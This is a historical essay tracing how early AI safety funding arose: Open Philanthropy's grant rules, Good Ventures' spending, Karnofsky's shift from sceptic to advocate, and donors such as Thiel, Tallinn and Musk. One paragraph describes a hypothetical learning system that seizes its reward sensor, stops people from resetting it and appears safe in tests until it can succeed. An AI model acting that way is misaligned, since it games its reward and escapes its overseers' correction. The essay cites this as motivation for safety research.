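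Karnofsky wanted as few people as possible to make decisions, because he thought a large group's compromise was seldom extraordinary. His long-term aim was to let the best-informed staff member largely determine the strategy and grants in each cause. In *Projects, People and Processes*, Karnofsky (2017) called this "people-based" giving. He contrasted it with the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research funder, where several reviewers typically score every proposal against fixed criteria. He saw the risk that trusted staff might decide "based on e.g. relationships rather than merit", but he thought scoring would leave too little room for unusual ideas.

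He also wrote in 2016 that if he asked his friends not to advise him or apply for money, he would lose the advice of some of the people whose opinions he valued most. To limit bias, staff had to disclose their connections to the decision-makers, look for the best counterarguments and consult colleagues who had no such ties. In August 2017, shortly after its candid disclosure about the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy stopped publicly disclosing personal relationships with the organisations it funded, so outsiders have had less information for judging later grants.

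### How much discretion the staff had

The process for a single grant was fairly simple. Toner, who managed it, describes it in *Our Grantmaking So Far*. A programme officer, the staff member responsible for a cause, heard of an opportunity and collected basic facts about it. The officer then asked senior colleagues for permission to express "strong interest" to the applicant, worked out the details and asked for final approval. Open Philanthropy, rather than the applicant, wrote the public description of the grant.

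A March 2017 update to Toner's post describes a "50/40/10 rule". Senior staff had to understand and support at least half of an officer's grants. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. The officer could give away the last 10% without persuading anyone, subject to some basic checks.

The sums were large for this field. Karnofsky writes in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that Open Philanthropy approved about $11 million in AI safety grants in 2016. (*Timeline of AI safety* lists only about $6.6 million for that year, presumably because some of the approved grants were not yet final.) If one officer had controlled a portfolio of that size under the new rule, senior staff would have had to be convinced of about $5.5 million and find another $4.4 million plausible. The officer alone could have decided on the last $1.1 million, about twice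 what the whole Singularity Institute spent in a year around 2011.

In practice AI was a less extreme case, because Karnofsky worked on it himself alongside Beckstead and Dewey. He was therefore both one of the people proposing AI grants and one of the two who approved them.

### What Moskovitz and Tuna kept

Tuna was the other person who approved them. The couple controlled their own money from the beginning. Under the 2012 agreement, GiveWell and Good Ventures each had full authority over its own resources and none over the other's. Karnofsky (2013) wrote in *Near-Term Grantmaking* that the two would assess grants together, but that Good Ventures would make the final decision and pay. If the couple turned down a grant that GiveWell thought important, GiveWell could only look for another donor.

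By 2016 every recommendation needed both Tuna's and Karnofsky's approval, and from 2017 the couple held two of the five seats on Open Philanthropy's board. They also paid the advisers through Good Ventures, which gave GiveWell $2,453,548 to cover Open Philanthropy's operating costs for the eight months before the separation, a rate of about $3.7 million a year. To protect its own independence, GiveWell capped the share of its operating costs that it would accept from Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy at 20% (GiveWell, 2017). Open Philanthropy had no such protection, and advisers whose salaries come from one family can't push that family very far.

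We don't know how often Tuna said no. Karnofsky reported in June 2012 that the two sides had not had a disagreement they could not resolve. But a veto can have an effect even if nobody uses it, because staff will rarely spend months on a proposal they expect the donor to reject. Tuna also worked on the research herself, which gave her a say long before a grant reached her for approval.

The couple's temperament may also have mattered. Tuna told Cha that Moskovitz was naturally more willing to take risks, and that she had to work consciously against her own caution. A more cautious couple could have hired the same advisers and still refused to fund work that would probably fail.

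### The sums compared

GiveWell's reports and Good Ventures' tax filings both show how much the couple was giving while the AI safety organisations were still tiny. ProPublica's *Good Ventures*, a page in its database of American charities' tax filings, lists the foundation's total expenses, including running costs, while GiveWell counted only the grants it knew about or had influenced.

For comparison, the Singularity Institute ran on about $500,000 in 2011, and FHI on about £475,000 a year from 2012 (about $760,000 at roughly $1.60 to the pound, the rate at the time). Together they cost about $1.26 million a year.

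| Year | Good Ventures' grants, by GiveWell's count | Good Ventures' total expenses, from tax filings | Ratio to the two institutes' $1.26 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $750,000 | $171,425 | 0.6 (using GiveWell's count) |
| 2012 | $3.1 million | $5.7 million | 4.5 |
| 2013 | about $9 million, to top charities only | $8.8 million | 7 |
| 2014 | $14.8 million, to recommended charities only | $35.6 million | 28 |

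The 2013 figure is the roughly $17 million total that GiveWell reported for its top charities, minus $8.1 million from other donors. The 2014 figure comes directly from GiveWell. The 2011 filing shows too little spending to include the grants Good Ventures announced that December, so the couple presumably paid them some other way. The filings also leave out a second legal entity, which spent $5.9 million in the year to June 2014, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. As a rough check, the filings for 2012 to 2014 add up to $50.2 million in expenses, while Cha reports 61 grants worth nearly $45 million over about the same period.

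The institutes' budgets are the weaker half of the comparison, because I have used one early figure for each throughout.

 If the Singularity Institute's budget had tripled by 2014, the couple would still have outspent the two organisations by about 16 to 1.

Moskovitz and Tuna were also putting money into the foundation much faster than it could spend it. In 2012 Good Ventures received $79 million in contributions and spent less than $6 million. By the end of 2014 the two legal entities together held about $450 million, and a year of both institutes' work would have cost less than 0.3% of that. The couple had enough money but lacked grants they believed in, which gave a great deal of power to whoever could supply such grants.

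The same figures suggest that the fortune alone did not set the agenda and that the donors were not looking for an excuse to fund AI. The couple had the money throughout these years and spent it largely on malaria nets, cash transfers and other work unrelated to AI. The large AI grants began only after the advisers had changed their minds about AI risk. Even in 2016, AI received about $11 million of the more than $100 million that Open Philanthropy approved, less than criminal justice, farm animals or pandemics.

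### Each without the other

GiveWell would have survived even if Karnofsky and his colleagues had never met Moskovitz and Tuna, since other donors gave its top charities $12.7 million in 2014. But most of those donors had come to GiveWell for proven charities. According to GiveWell, its top charities received $17.36 million in 2013, while recommendations from GiveWell Labs brought in only $0.9 million. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that Open Philanthropy's work was aimed mainly at major philanthropists, because its reasons would often fail to convince anyone who didn't already trust it.

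A generous estimate is that GiveWell's other donors would have given AI about 11% of their donations, the same share as Open Philanthropy did in 2016. Based on their 2014 giving, that is $1.4 million a year. This would have more than doubled the income of MIRI and FHI, so the advisers could have mattered a good deal to both without a billionaire. It would not have paid for a new centre at Berkeley or a $30 million grant to OpenAI. The advisers might have found another rich donor, but Tuna had spent a year looking around before she chose them, and few donors that rich want advisers to choose their causes.

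The couple could have hired a different adviser, such as Laura Arrillaga-Andreessen, who taught philanthropy at Stanford and already advised them. With a conventional adviser they would probably still have given away billions, and some of it might well have gone to work on pandemics, which interested them and which governments already took seriously. They would have been less likely to fund work on AI risk, because someone had to tell them that the small minority who worried about it might be right.

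It is harder to say what an adviser with Karnofsky's method but without his acquaintances would have done. They would have had the same list, and AI would probably have been on it, along with supervolcanoes. The method would also have allowed them to side with a minority of experts, but it gave no way to choose which minority. Karnofsky had been talking to Shulman and others for years, and he could ask people he knew to explain the argument and answer his objections. An adviser outside the network would probably have followed the procedure for a shallow investigation and phoned a few AI professors, and in 2013 most of them would have said there was nothing to worry about.

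## What changed Open Philanthropy's mind between 2012 and 2016

In May 2012 Karnofsky advised donors to withhold money from the Singularity Institute, but in May 2016 he announced that AI risk would get more of Open Philanthropy's senior staff time that year than any other cause. No other funder in the field has documented a change of mind so fully. The record includes his 2012 critique, transcripts of two long meetings with MIRI, and his September 2016 account of what changed his mind.

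In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), Karnofsky called his shift from sceptic to advocate "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's decision to take on AI safety work. His reasons for changing his mind therefore explain much of why the field's largest funder chose this cause.

### Five years of doubt

When Vassar and Shulman explained the danger to Karnofsky in 2007, he accepted much of what they said. In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, he recalls agreeing that extremely powerful AI was possible and that nobody had a particular reason to expect it to share human values. This fits what he wrote on the GiveWell blog in June 2010, that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off.

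He held back because he felt unqualified to judge the case. He looked at who else believed it and found that hardly anyone with relevant expertise did. He assumed the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. The institute's staff also seemed to him to overrate themselves, since they thought they might build a general AI on their own, well ahead of everyone else.

In 2011 he began to spend more time on the question, mostly his own. He isn't entirely sure why, but he offers two reasons. GiveWell was starting to think about projects whose results it couldn't measure, and the people who had introduced him to the institute were taking more interest in GiveWell and asking him about donating to the institute. The second reason shows a modest effect of the network, since rationalists who wanted his opinion of their favourite charity got him to study it, though they didn't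 get the answer they wanted.

In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn tried to supply the endorsement that Karnofsky was missing. He quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of general AI, as telling a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". This second-hand remark by one engineer evidently didn't satisfy Karnofsky, who was still complaining a year later that the institute lacked impressive endorsements.

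### The critique of 2012

Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes for distance and traffic and shows the best one to the driver, who decides whether to take it. An agent does the same calculation but carries out the best action itself.

He argued that programmers can nearly always separate these two steps, so they could build an extremely intelligent machine that only made suggestions. Such a machine would have no goal of its own and so no reason to trick anybody. People could ask it how to design a safe agent, and its answers might be good enough to make the institute's earlier theories pointless.

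His other two objections were about the theories themselves. Even if the institute built an agent with a formal proof of its safety, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the proof, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because nobody would have tested the machine before releasing it. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. Overall, he expected the institute's work to have no effect, but he thought that if it had one, it would make human extinction more likely.

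He had doubts about the organisation too. Someone had stolen $118,803 from it in 2009, about 22% of that year's $541,080 budget. Its staff also spent much of their time on things with little connection to AI. The first project in Karnofsky's notes of the February 2011 interview is Vassar's plan for a panel of experts to make sense of research on topics such as diet.

Some of the comments on his critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, were better than he might have expected. Muehlhauser, the institute's new director, agreed with most of the complaints about past management and listed reforms. Yudkowsky responded to the point about tools, writing that designing a safe tool requires getting the mathematics right, which is hardly any easier than it is for an agent. A systems administrator wrote that once one of his programs answers questions reliably, he lets it act by itself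 because he doesn't want it to keep prompting him. On this view, people would turn tools into agents for convenience, whatever the original designers intended.

In the same post, Karnofsky called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy and said that GiveWell Labs would investigate it. He suggested that donors who cared about it put their money in a fund and wait for better organisations. By 2012, the network had largely persuaded him that existential risk deserved donors' attention, but not that he should support the Singularity Institute or accept its account of AI.

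### Asking around in San Francisco

After GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on AI professionally. He was surprised to learn from them that most of their colleagues had no interest in MIRI's questions, or avoided them for fear of looking unserious, but didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. He began to suspect that the experts' silence didn't reflect a strong argument against the risk.

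Karnofsky also kept talking to MIRI. In October 2013 he met its staff with Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who were advising him on science, according to Open Philanthropy's 2015 cause report, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he presses for details of who is doing what. Yudkowsky's next task was to describe the open problems in Friendly AI, perhaps in a first draft on Facebook. Amodei was not part of MIRI's circle, but his tie was among those Open Philanthropy disclosed with its 2017 grant to OpenAI, and it went back to the years when Karnofsky was still making up his mind.

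On 16 January 2014 Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky again. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), is the best evidence of what he thought before *Superintelligence* came out. Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he tried to fund work on bioterrorism, nanotechnology and AI. Karnofsky answered, "less than Good Ventures has". He called existential risks a great opportunity with far too little funding, and said he and his colleagues would probably do something about them.

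Karnofsky was much less convinced about AI. He told the two men that he disagreed with them, and that a general AI, if anyone built one, was overwhelmingly likely to be a good thing. Yudkowsky asked whether their different expectations of how AI would develop might explain their whole disagreement, and Karnofsky thought it possible. He still said he would consider putting some money into the area.

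In the transcript, Karnofsky also warned that thought experiments wouldn't often change his mind. When Yudkowsky argued that humanity would probably settle other stars if it survived, Karnofsky doubted it but said he would easily change his mind if the people who knew the subject disagreed with him. Yudkowsky offered to get some of them to say so, and Karnofsky agreed that this was probably a more productive way to persuade him.

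GiveWell's staff started a shallow investigation of AI risk that same month and talked to a few AI researchers. In late June, about a week before *Superintelligence* came out in Britain, a GiveWell blog post explained that they were trying to learn whether AI researchers were inactive because they were justifiably confident that nobody needed to act yet, or whether they were neglecting something useful. The post's author tentatively guessed that it was neglect, and hoped to make AI a priority if that was right.

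### The book and the conference

Karnofsky had skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release. He thought its message was very similar to the one MIRI had been putting forward without much success, but presented more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore the book or pan it.

Karnofsky later called the book's reception his "most dramatic update" on the question. Public figures praised the book. Stuart Russell, whom Karnofsky regarded as a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Karnofsky also read the critics, including researchers in an online debate on the website Edge.org, and found their objections weak. None of them used anything like his distinction between tools and agents, so he began to doubt that it explained the experts' lack of interest. Friends in AI research also told him that many of the book's points were new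 to their colleagues.

Karnofsky and his staff paused their investigation because they had heard that the Future of Life Institute was planning a conference on the subject. They planned to send representatives, who they hoped could tell them where the debate stood. The conference took place in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and Karnofsky relied on reports from attendees.

The meeting produced an open letter, which Karnofsky thought too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. He was more impressed that AI researchers and people worried about AI had discussed the question face to face, and nobody had produced the decisive counterargument he had long expected. By early 2015 he believed that the alignment problem was a real risk. He also concluded that the experts he had been deferring to since 2007 did not exist, because no academic field had the relevant expertise.

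In 2016 the article *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported that the Future of Life Institute, which organised the conference, had "in part won over" Karnofsky. This is probably not independent evidence, since he had already discussed the conference in public.

### From a real risk to the top priority

Karnofsky still wasn't sure that Open Philanthropy should make AI a priority. The developments that had convinced him might also have convinced other donors, and after Elon Musk's gift the cause might no longer be neglected. To address this doubt in 2015, Open Philanthropy examined the grant programme that Musk's money had made possible, decided to add to it, and hired Daniel Dewey to survey the whole field.

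His opinion of how soon powerful AI might arrive also changed that year. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He held this estimate with only moderate confidence, but was highly confident that the chance was at least 1%.

The forecast strongly influenced the decision. Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* that AI would have been a focus area even if the forecast chance had been negligible, but not such a high priority. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, but he thought the stakes were high enough for even a modest chance to justify the priority, and that few people were working to reduce the risk.

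For a long time his biggest reservation had been that nobody could do useful work so far in advance. By 2016 he had examples of work that researchers could start on. One concerned a learning system that gets a numerical reward for doing its job. A sufficiently clever system might take control of the sensor that measures the reward, set it permanently to the maximum and stop anyone from switching it back. It might show no sign of this until it was powerful enough to succeed, so it could look safe in tests. Researchers could already try to design systems that wouldn't behave like this.

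The network was much more directly involved in this stage than in the previous one. Dewey, who surveyed the field, had worked at FHI and the Future of Life Institute and been a research associate at MIRI. Karnofsky counted these connections as an advantage. He also worked on the forecast with people he called close technical advisers. Paul Christiano was advising Open Philanthropy by then, and Karnofsky included Christiano's proposals among the research problems that deserved work. A funder with different advisers might have accepted that the risk was real but expected powerful AI to be fifty years away, and so spent its staff time on pandemics instead.

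Karnofsky admitted that he might be in an "echo chamber", in which his closest advisers and the effective altruists reinforced his views. As a check, he and his colleagues asked to speak with 35 AI researchers they did not know well, and made a special effort to find sceptics. They had spoken to 25 by the time he announced the decision. About three-quarters of these were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies, and the rest were students or junior researchers. Few were strongly sceptical, and most seemed broadly supportive.

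The check was worth doing but not very demanding. A few prominent researchers whom Karnofsky expected to be highly sceptical refused to talk, so the sample probably leaned towards agreement. Most of the others hadn't thought much about the risks and may have been polite to a potential funder who had.

The commitment was mainly of time, because Karnofsky saw few grants that were ready to make and thought senior staff had to get to know the field before they could find more. The next year, Dewey (2017) told an audience of effective altruists in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that AI risk was still taking up a lot of senior staff's time.

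### People, arguments and events

| What moved him | Kind of cause | Weight he gave it | The network's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks with people in AI research, from 2013 | People | The start of the main change | Unclear, since he doesn't name most of them |
| The reception of *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Event | The "most dramatic update" | Bostrom wrote the book, but outsiders praised it |
| The Puerto Rico conference, January 2015 | Event | Another major update | Tallinn had helped to found the organiser |
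| Progress in deep learning and reinforcement learning | Argument | Secondary | Small |
| A better opinion of effective altruists | People | Secondary | Large |
| Reading about the history of science and philanthropy | Argument | Secondary | Small |
| Better management at MIRI | Event | Secondary | MIRI's own reforms |
| His social circle, including Nick Beckstead | People | "Relatively minor" | Large |
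| Dewey's survey and the shorter forecast, 2015 | Argument | Made the cause more attractive after he accepted the risk | Large |

The secondary arguments gave Karnofsky reasons to drop his main objection of 2012, and they came from machine learning rather than from MIRI. He came to think that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, might make it easier to build an agent than a tool. He had also assumed that people would be able to see how an intelligent program reached its conclusions, but the new learning systems made this look very hard.

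Reading history also led Karnofsky to take unusual arguments more seriously, whoever made them. In 2007 he distrusted people who reached strange conclusions by simple logic, with no experiments to correct them, and he expected to find that they usually looked foolish in hindsight. Instead he was struck by how often the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who reasoned this way, had been ahead of his time, for example in calling for the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women. Karnofsky acknowledges that history also contains plenty of failed predictions.

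Karnofsky ranked two events as most important, and both consisted of people reacting to an argument that members of the network had developed. The network had failed to persuade him in person for about seven years. It succeeded after Bostrom wrote a book that third parties respected and the Future of Life Institute got AI researchers to talk to the people who were worried. The network did influence him, but less directly than the network view usually implies.

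Friends may also have mattered more than he allows. When he calls his social circle a minor factor, he means time spent with effective altruists. He says he had little social contact with them apart from Beckstead, though he met a fair number through work, and that his other housemates were sympathetic to the movement but not closely involved. But he learned what AI researchers thought largely from friends who worked in AI, and he lists this among his main reasons. Without friends in the field, he would have had a much harder time finding out why computer scientists were silent. So the people who influenced him most may have been friends outside effective altruism, which fits Granovetter's theory of weak ties better than the picture of a closed circle.

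Beckstead could explain what people at FHI believed, but Karnofsky also met people in the movement on visits to Britain in 2014 and 2015. The shared house is therefore unlikely to have been the deciding factor.

### The same message, better received

If the book's message was much the same as MIRI's, something else must have changed, possibly the messenger. MIRI's case came mostly from a self-taught researcher's blog posts, while Bostrom was an Oxford professor published by a university press. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had touched on this in January 2014. Muehlhauser wondered whether Karnofsky really disagreed with them or with Bostrom, whose view he considered broader. Yudkowsky doubted that he and Bostrom differed much, and said that Bostrom "just says it in a much nicer fashion".

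But Karnofsky had read the book before its release, and by his own account its style and its author's position didn't convince him. He changed his mind when he saw how other people responded. This was reasonable, because he learned something from their response that he couldn't have learned from the text.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose he thought it 75% likely that the experts had a strong counterargument. If they had one, a famous book would probably provoke somebody into publishing it, so he would see only a 20% chance of hearing nothing convincing. If they had none, that chance would be 90%. When the book comes out and no convincing reply appears, the possibility that they have a strong counterargument gets a weight of 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, and the possibility that they don't gets 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The chance that a strong counterargument exists falls from 75% to 40%, although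 the argument for worrying has not changed.

In 2012, computer scientists' silence had been much weaker evidence that they couldn't refute Yudkowsky, because few of them read LessWrong, where he wrote. Russell's agreement was also new. He was a career AI researcher at Berkeley and spoke in public, so Karnofsky could trust him in a way that he couldn't trust Tallinn's quotation from an engineer.

The weak point is Karnofsky's judgement that the critics' replies were poor. AI researchers did criticise the book, and someone new to the debate might have found their criticisms persuasive. Karnofsky had already spent seven years talking with the other side, so he knew the usual answers. Karnofsky's critics could fairly say that those conversations had prepared him to find objections unconvincing. His defenders could reply that he had also spent years looking for good objections, and had published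 his own best attempt.

Another, less flattering explanation is that AI risk had become a respectable concern. In 2012 a funder who took it seriously might have looked like a crank, but by early 2015 he would have shared that concern with Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. Karnofsky considered whether a wish to avoid low-status people and ideas had slowed him down, and wrote that it didn't feel that way to him. But the idea's respectability and the evidence for it grew at the same time, so it's hard to tell from outside which one he was responding to.

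### How reliable is the account?

Karnofsky wrote his account after he had made AI a priority, when he had reason to present the decision as a considered one. Earlier documents allow some checks on it, and they support the main sequence. In January 2014 he was sceptical about AI but open to funding work on it, and more willing to listen to experts than to thought experiments, as he later described. The cause report, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, is also consistent with his account. In the copy on GiveWell's website, the staff write that they already knew the arguments when they started, and first tried to find out why mainstream computer scientists had hardly engaged with them.

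Karnofsky gets some details wrong, or at least muddles them. He mentions attending the 2011 Singularity Summit, but links to his June 2010 post about that year's Summit. He also writes that he made the hopeful guess of June 2014 about AI researchers' neglect, but it comes from *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, a post under Alexander Berger's name. Karnofsky may have drafted the passage or agreed with it at the time. If the guess was Berger's, however, a colleague was ready to make AI a priority before the book came out, and the change of mind was less Karnofsky's alone than it seems.

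The most important difference between Karnofsky's 2012 and 2016 accounts is the role they give to experts. In 2016 he wrote that the lack of expert endorsements had been a strong sign of hidden counterarguments, and that the tool objection was his best guess at what they were. In 2012 he gave most space to his own objections. He mentioned endorsements later in the post, as a reason to doubt the institute's competence, because an organisation that argued well ought to have won more support. He also said then that he had long thought other people better qualified to judge, so the two accounts are compatible. But the later one makes his change of mind look neater, because a single discovery about the experts could remove the main obstacle if that obstacle had always been their silence. If his own objections mattered as much as they seemed to in 2012, the technical lessons about reinforcement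 learning deserve more prominence than he gave them.

The dates and order of events are therefore fairly trustworthy. The weights he assigns to each cause are less so, because he says that some of the changes were hard to trace and that they reinforced one another.

### What unpublished records could add

Emails between Karnofsky, Shulman and Vassar from 2007 onwards would be the most useful evidence. The published record contains almost nothing from Shulman's or Vassar's side, so we know they talked to Karnofsky but not which of their points influenced him. If he was repeating Shulman's reasons to colleagues in 2013, when he still disagreed with MIRI in public, private conversation mattered more than his account suggests. The January 2014 transcript also replaces the names of several people he had argued with since 2007. Knowing who they were would show how many later worked for him or received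 grants.

The notes of the 2014 investigation would show which AI researchers the staff phoned and who had suggested them. If most of the names came from MIRI and its friends, the finding that experts had no good counterargument would be weaker. The reports from Puerto Rico would be useful for the same reason, since Karnofsky learned about the conference secondhand.

Messages between Karnofsky and Cari Tuna could settle what part she played in the decision, which the public documents don't cover. She had to approve the grants, but Karnofsky's account deals only with his own thinking. If she was keen on AI before he was, or held him back until 2016, the donors had a larger part in the decision than he gives them. The messages presumably belong to Coefficient Giving now, since Karnofsky left the organisation in April 2024 (editor's note to Karnofsky 2014, *Update on Open Philanthropy Project*).

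## Money that came from outside the network

Open Philanthropy, which later became the field's main funder, started by adding to another donor's money. Its only 2015 AI safety grant listed in *Timeline of AI safety* was about $1.2 million for a research competition that Elon Musk had already funded. If donors like Musk were paying for this work without the circle's help, the circle mattered less than the network view implies. But if the same few people had shaped those donors' concerns and choice of grantees, the donations were only another way for the circle to raise funds.

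This section grades each source of money by how the donor became interested in AI safety and who picked the grantees. "The circle" means people who worked for MIRI, FHI, CEA or GiveWell (including Open Philanthropy), or who regularly advised them. A source is tied if the circle was central to both, independent if the circle had no known part in either, and partly tied otherwise.

### Thiel and Tallinn

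Peter Thiel began supporting the Singularity Institute before GiveWell existed. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he matched other people's donations up to $100,000 in a campaign that ran from December 2005 to February 2006, and he joined the institute's board of advisers six days before the campaign ended. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) announced another matching campaign that he backed, this time for $400,000. In early 2011, the institute's staff told Karnofsky that Thiel had given $250,000 over the past year, which was between 36% and 50% of the institute's income.

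AI was one of several unusual causes Thiel liked. At an event he called "Breakthrough Philanthropy", his foundation offered to match what each guest gave to eight groups, up to $1,000 per guest for each group. According to Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes*, the eight included the Seasteading Institute, which wants to build cities at sea, and the SENS Foundation, which works on ageing. About 200 people came, so the Singularity Institute, also one of the eight, could have got at most about $200,000 from the match.

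This suggests that Thiel had a general taste for radical technology that did not come from the circle. But his money for AI safety went to a single organisation that he advised, and its staff decided how to spend it. When Michael Vassar left in 2012 to start MetaMed, a company selling personalised medical research, Thiel put $500,000 into that too. His giving counts as tied, although GiveWell was not involved. MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 over the institute's whole history, about a tenth of what Open Philanthropy has since given.

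Jaan Tallinn is harder to classify. He and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched gifts to the Singularity Institute up to $125,000 in the winter of 2010–11. MIRI puts his lifetime total at $1,631,447, within $5,000 of Thiel's, though its totals can include matching funds. In May and June 2011 he spent six weeks arguing the institute's case to Karnofsky. Dario Amodei, who later advised Open Philanthropy, joined their first phone call, according to Timelines Wiki. That was more than two years before he went with Karnofsky to meet MIRI.

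Tallinn helped to found the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and was a prominent donor to FHI and an early backer of OpenAI, according to Fortune (2020). In December 2017 he gave about $5 million to the grants programme of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that assists researchers in the field. Andrew Critch, who ran it, had helped to found the Center for Applied Rationality, which took over the Singularity Institute's teaching.

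Tallinn had his own fortune from Skype, and he supported the Singularity Institute while GiveWell was advising donors against it. He also worked with people who had no post in the circle, such as Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who became president of the Future of Life Institute. These facts suggest he was independent, but his first known AI safety gift went to Yudkowsky's institute, and he lobbied the most important sceptic on its behalf. He seems more like a member of the network with his own money than an outside donor, so his giving also counts as tied to the network.

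Tallinn's most effective gift may have been the small sum that paid for the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015. He was its only funder, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The institute spent 5% of its $2.9 million that year on conferences, mostly this one, so it probably cost no more than about $145,000. Within two weeks of the conference, Musk had promised the institute $10 million.

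### Musk's ten million dollars

Musk said that he was responding to the AI researchers who had signed the institute's open letter: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (quoted in Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). But he had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in October 2014, before the conference or the letter, so the conference can't have caused his concern. It probably affected when he gave and which organisation received the money.

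He already had ties to the network. CSER (2015) described him as one of its advisers when it announced the gift. Fortune reports that Bostrom's views influenced him and that he funded FHI, although this funding may only be the money FHI received through the gift. However, the person known to have alarmed him about AI was Demis Hassabis, an AI developer.

The Future of Life Institute was less than a year old. It was separate from MIRI and FHI but had many ties to them. Tallinn was one of its founders, and Timelines Wiki credits MIRI with helping to organise the Puerto Rico conference. Three people on the institute's 2015 lists of contacts and volunteers, Viktoriya Krakovna, János Kramár and Max Kesin, are also listed as MIRI donors, with lifetime gifts of roughly $33,000 to $50,000 each. MIRI doesn't date these gifts, so some may have come later.

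The institute distributed the money in a way that was new for the field. Thiel and Tallinn had given to people they knew, but the institute invited anyone at a university or other non-profit to apply. It planned to award $6 million of Musk's gift in a first round and keep $4 million for later. Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. After an initial review, the finalists sent fuller proposals, and a panel decided the awards in late June. On 1 July the institute announced 37 winners, about one applicant in eight.

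The Future of Life Institute's annual report gives a total of $7.1 million for its 2015 AI safety grants, while its archive page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The 37 recommended awards listed in the annual report add up to $6,704,830, about 6% of what applicants had asked for.

The competition's rules also affected what it paid for. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), in which Open Philanthropy's staff explained their part in the competition, the institute told finalists that a $100,000 project had a much better chance than a $250,000 one. It also capped overheads, the share a university takes for its running costs, at 15%. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought the pressure to keep budgets small might be one reason, and might partly explain why deep learning, then the fastest-moving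 part of AI, was under-represented among the winners.

### Who won

The institute published each winner's name, host and award, but not their earlier connections, so a count of ties to MIRI and FHI has to rely on what is publicly known about their careers. Eight winners had a fairly clear tie:

- Nick Bostrom and Owain Evans worked at FHI.
- Benja Fallenstein and Katja Grace worked at MIRI.
- Anna Salamon and Kaj Sotala had worked for the Singularity Institute.
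- Paul Christiano had written a paper with Yudkowsky, and had started the forecasting project AI Impacts with Grace, with money that came through MIRI.
- Owen Cotton-Barratt worked at CEA, FHI's close neighbour in Oxford.

Two more cases are arguable. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford researcher, had gone with Karnofsky to question MIRI's staff in 2013, and his award was for a summer programme run by the Center for Applied Rationality. Ramana Kumar, at Cambridge, received money to apply formal proof methods to "reflective reasoning", a MIRI speciality and one of the subjects of its first research workshop in 2012.

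| Winners | Awards | Amount | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear earlier tie | 8 | $2,327,949 | 35% |
| Arguable tie | 2 | $124,800 | 2% |
| No known earlier tie | 27 | $4,252,081 | 63% |

Between 27 and 29 of the 37 winners had no known earlier tie to MIRI or FHI. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) counts eight awards to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, plus one to the Center for Applied Rationality and one to its summer programme. Subtracting those ten also leaves 27, but the update does not name the eight, and its list may differ from the one used here.

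The network's share of the money was larger than its share of the awards because of one grant. Bostrom received $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre on AI strategy. It was the only centre the competition funded, and it received 22% of all the money. The other nine winners with clear or arguable ties to the network received about 18% of the remaining money. MIRI's two awards totalled just under $300,000.

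The "no known earlier tie" category includes two winners who arguably had one. Stuart Russell won the largest project award, $342,727, and his textbook had cited Yudkowsky in 2009. Seth Baum had co-founded another small institute on global catastrophic risks. Without them, the category would have 25 winners and 57% of the money. Most of the others are computer scientists, such as Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State, who already had careers and could have continued them without this field.

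### Who chose them

If the panel was independent, this would be good evidence against the network view. In its annual report, the institute said it had 16 grant reviewers but did not name them. Open Philanthropy named only one, its own adviser Dario Amodei. Daniel Dewey, then at FHI, helped run the competition and was one of Open Philanthropy's main contacts. Some applicants told Open Philanthropy's advisers they were worried about who was on the panel, but Open Philanthropy did not publish their reasons.

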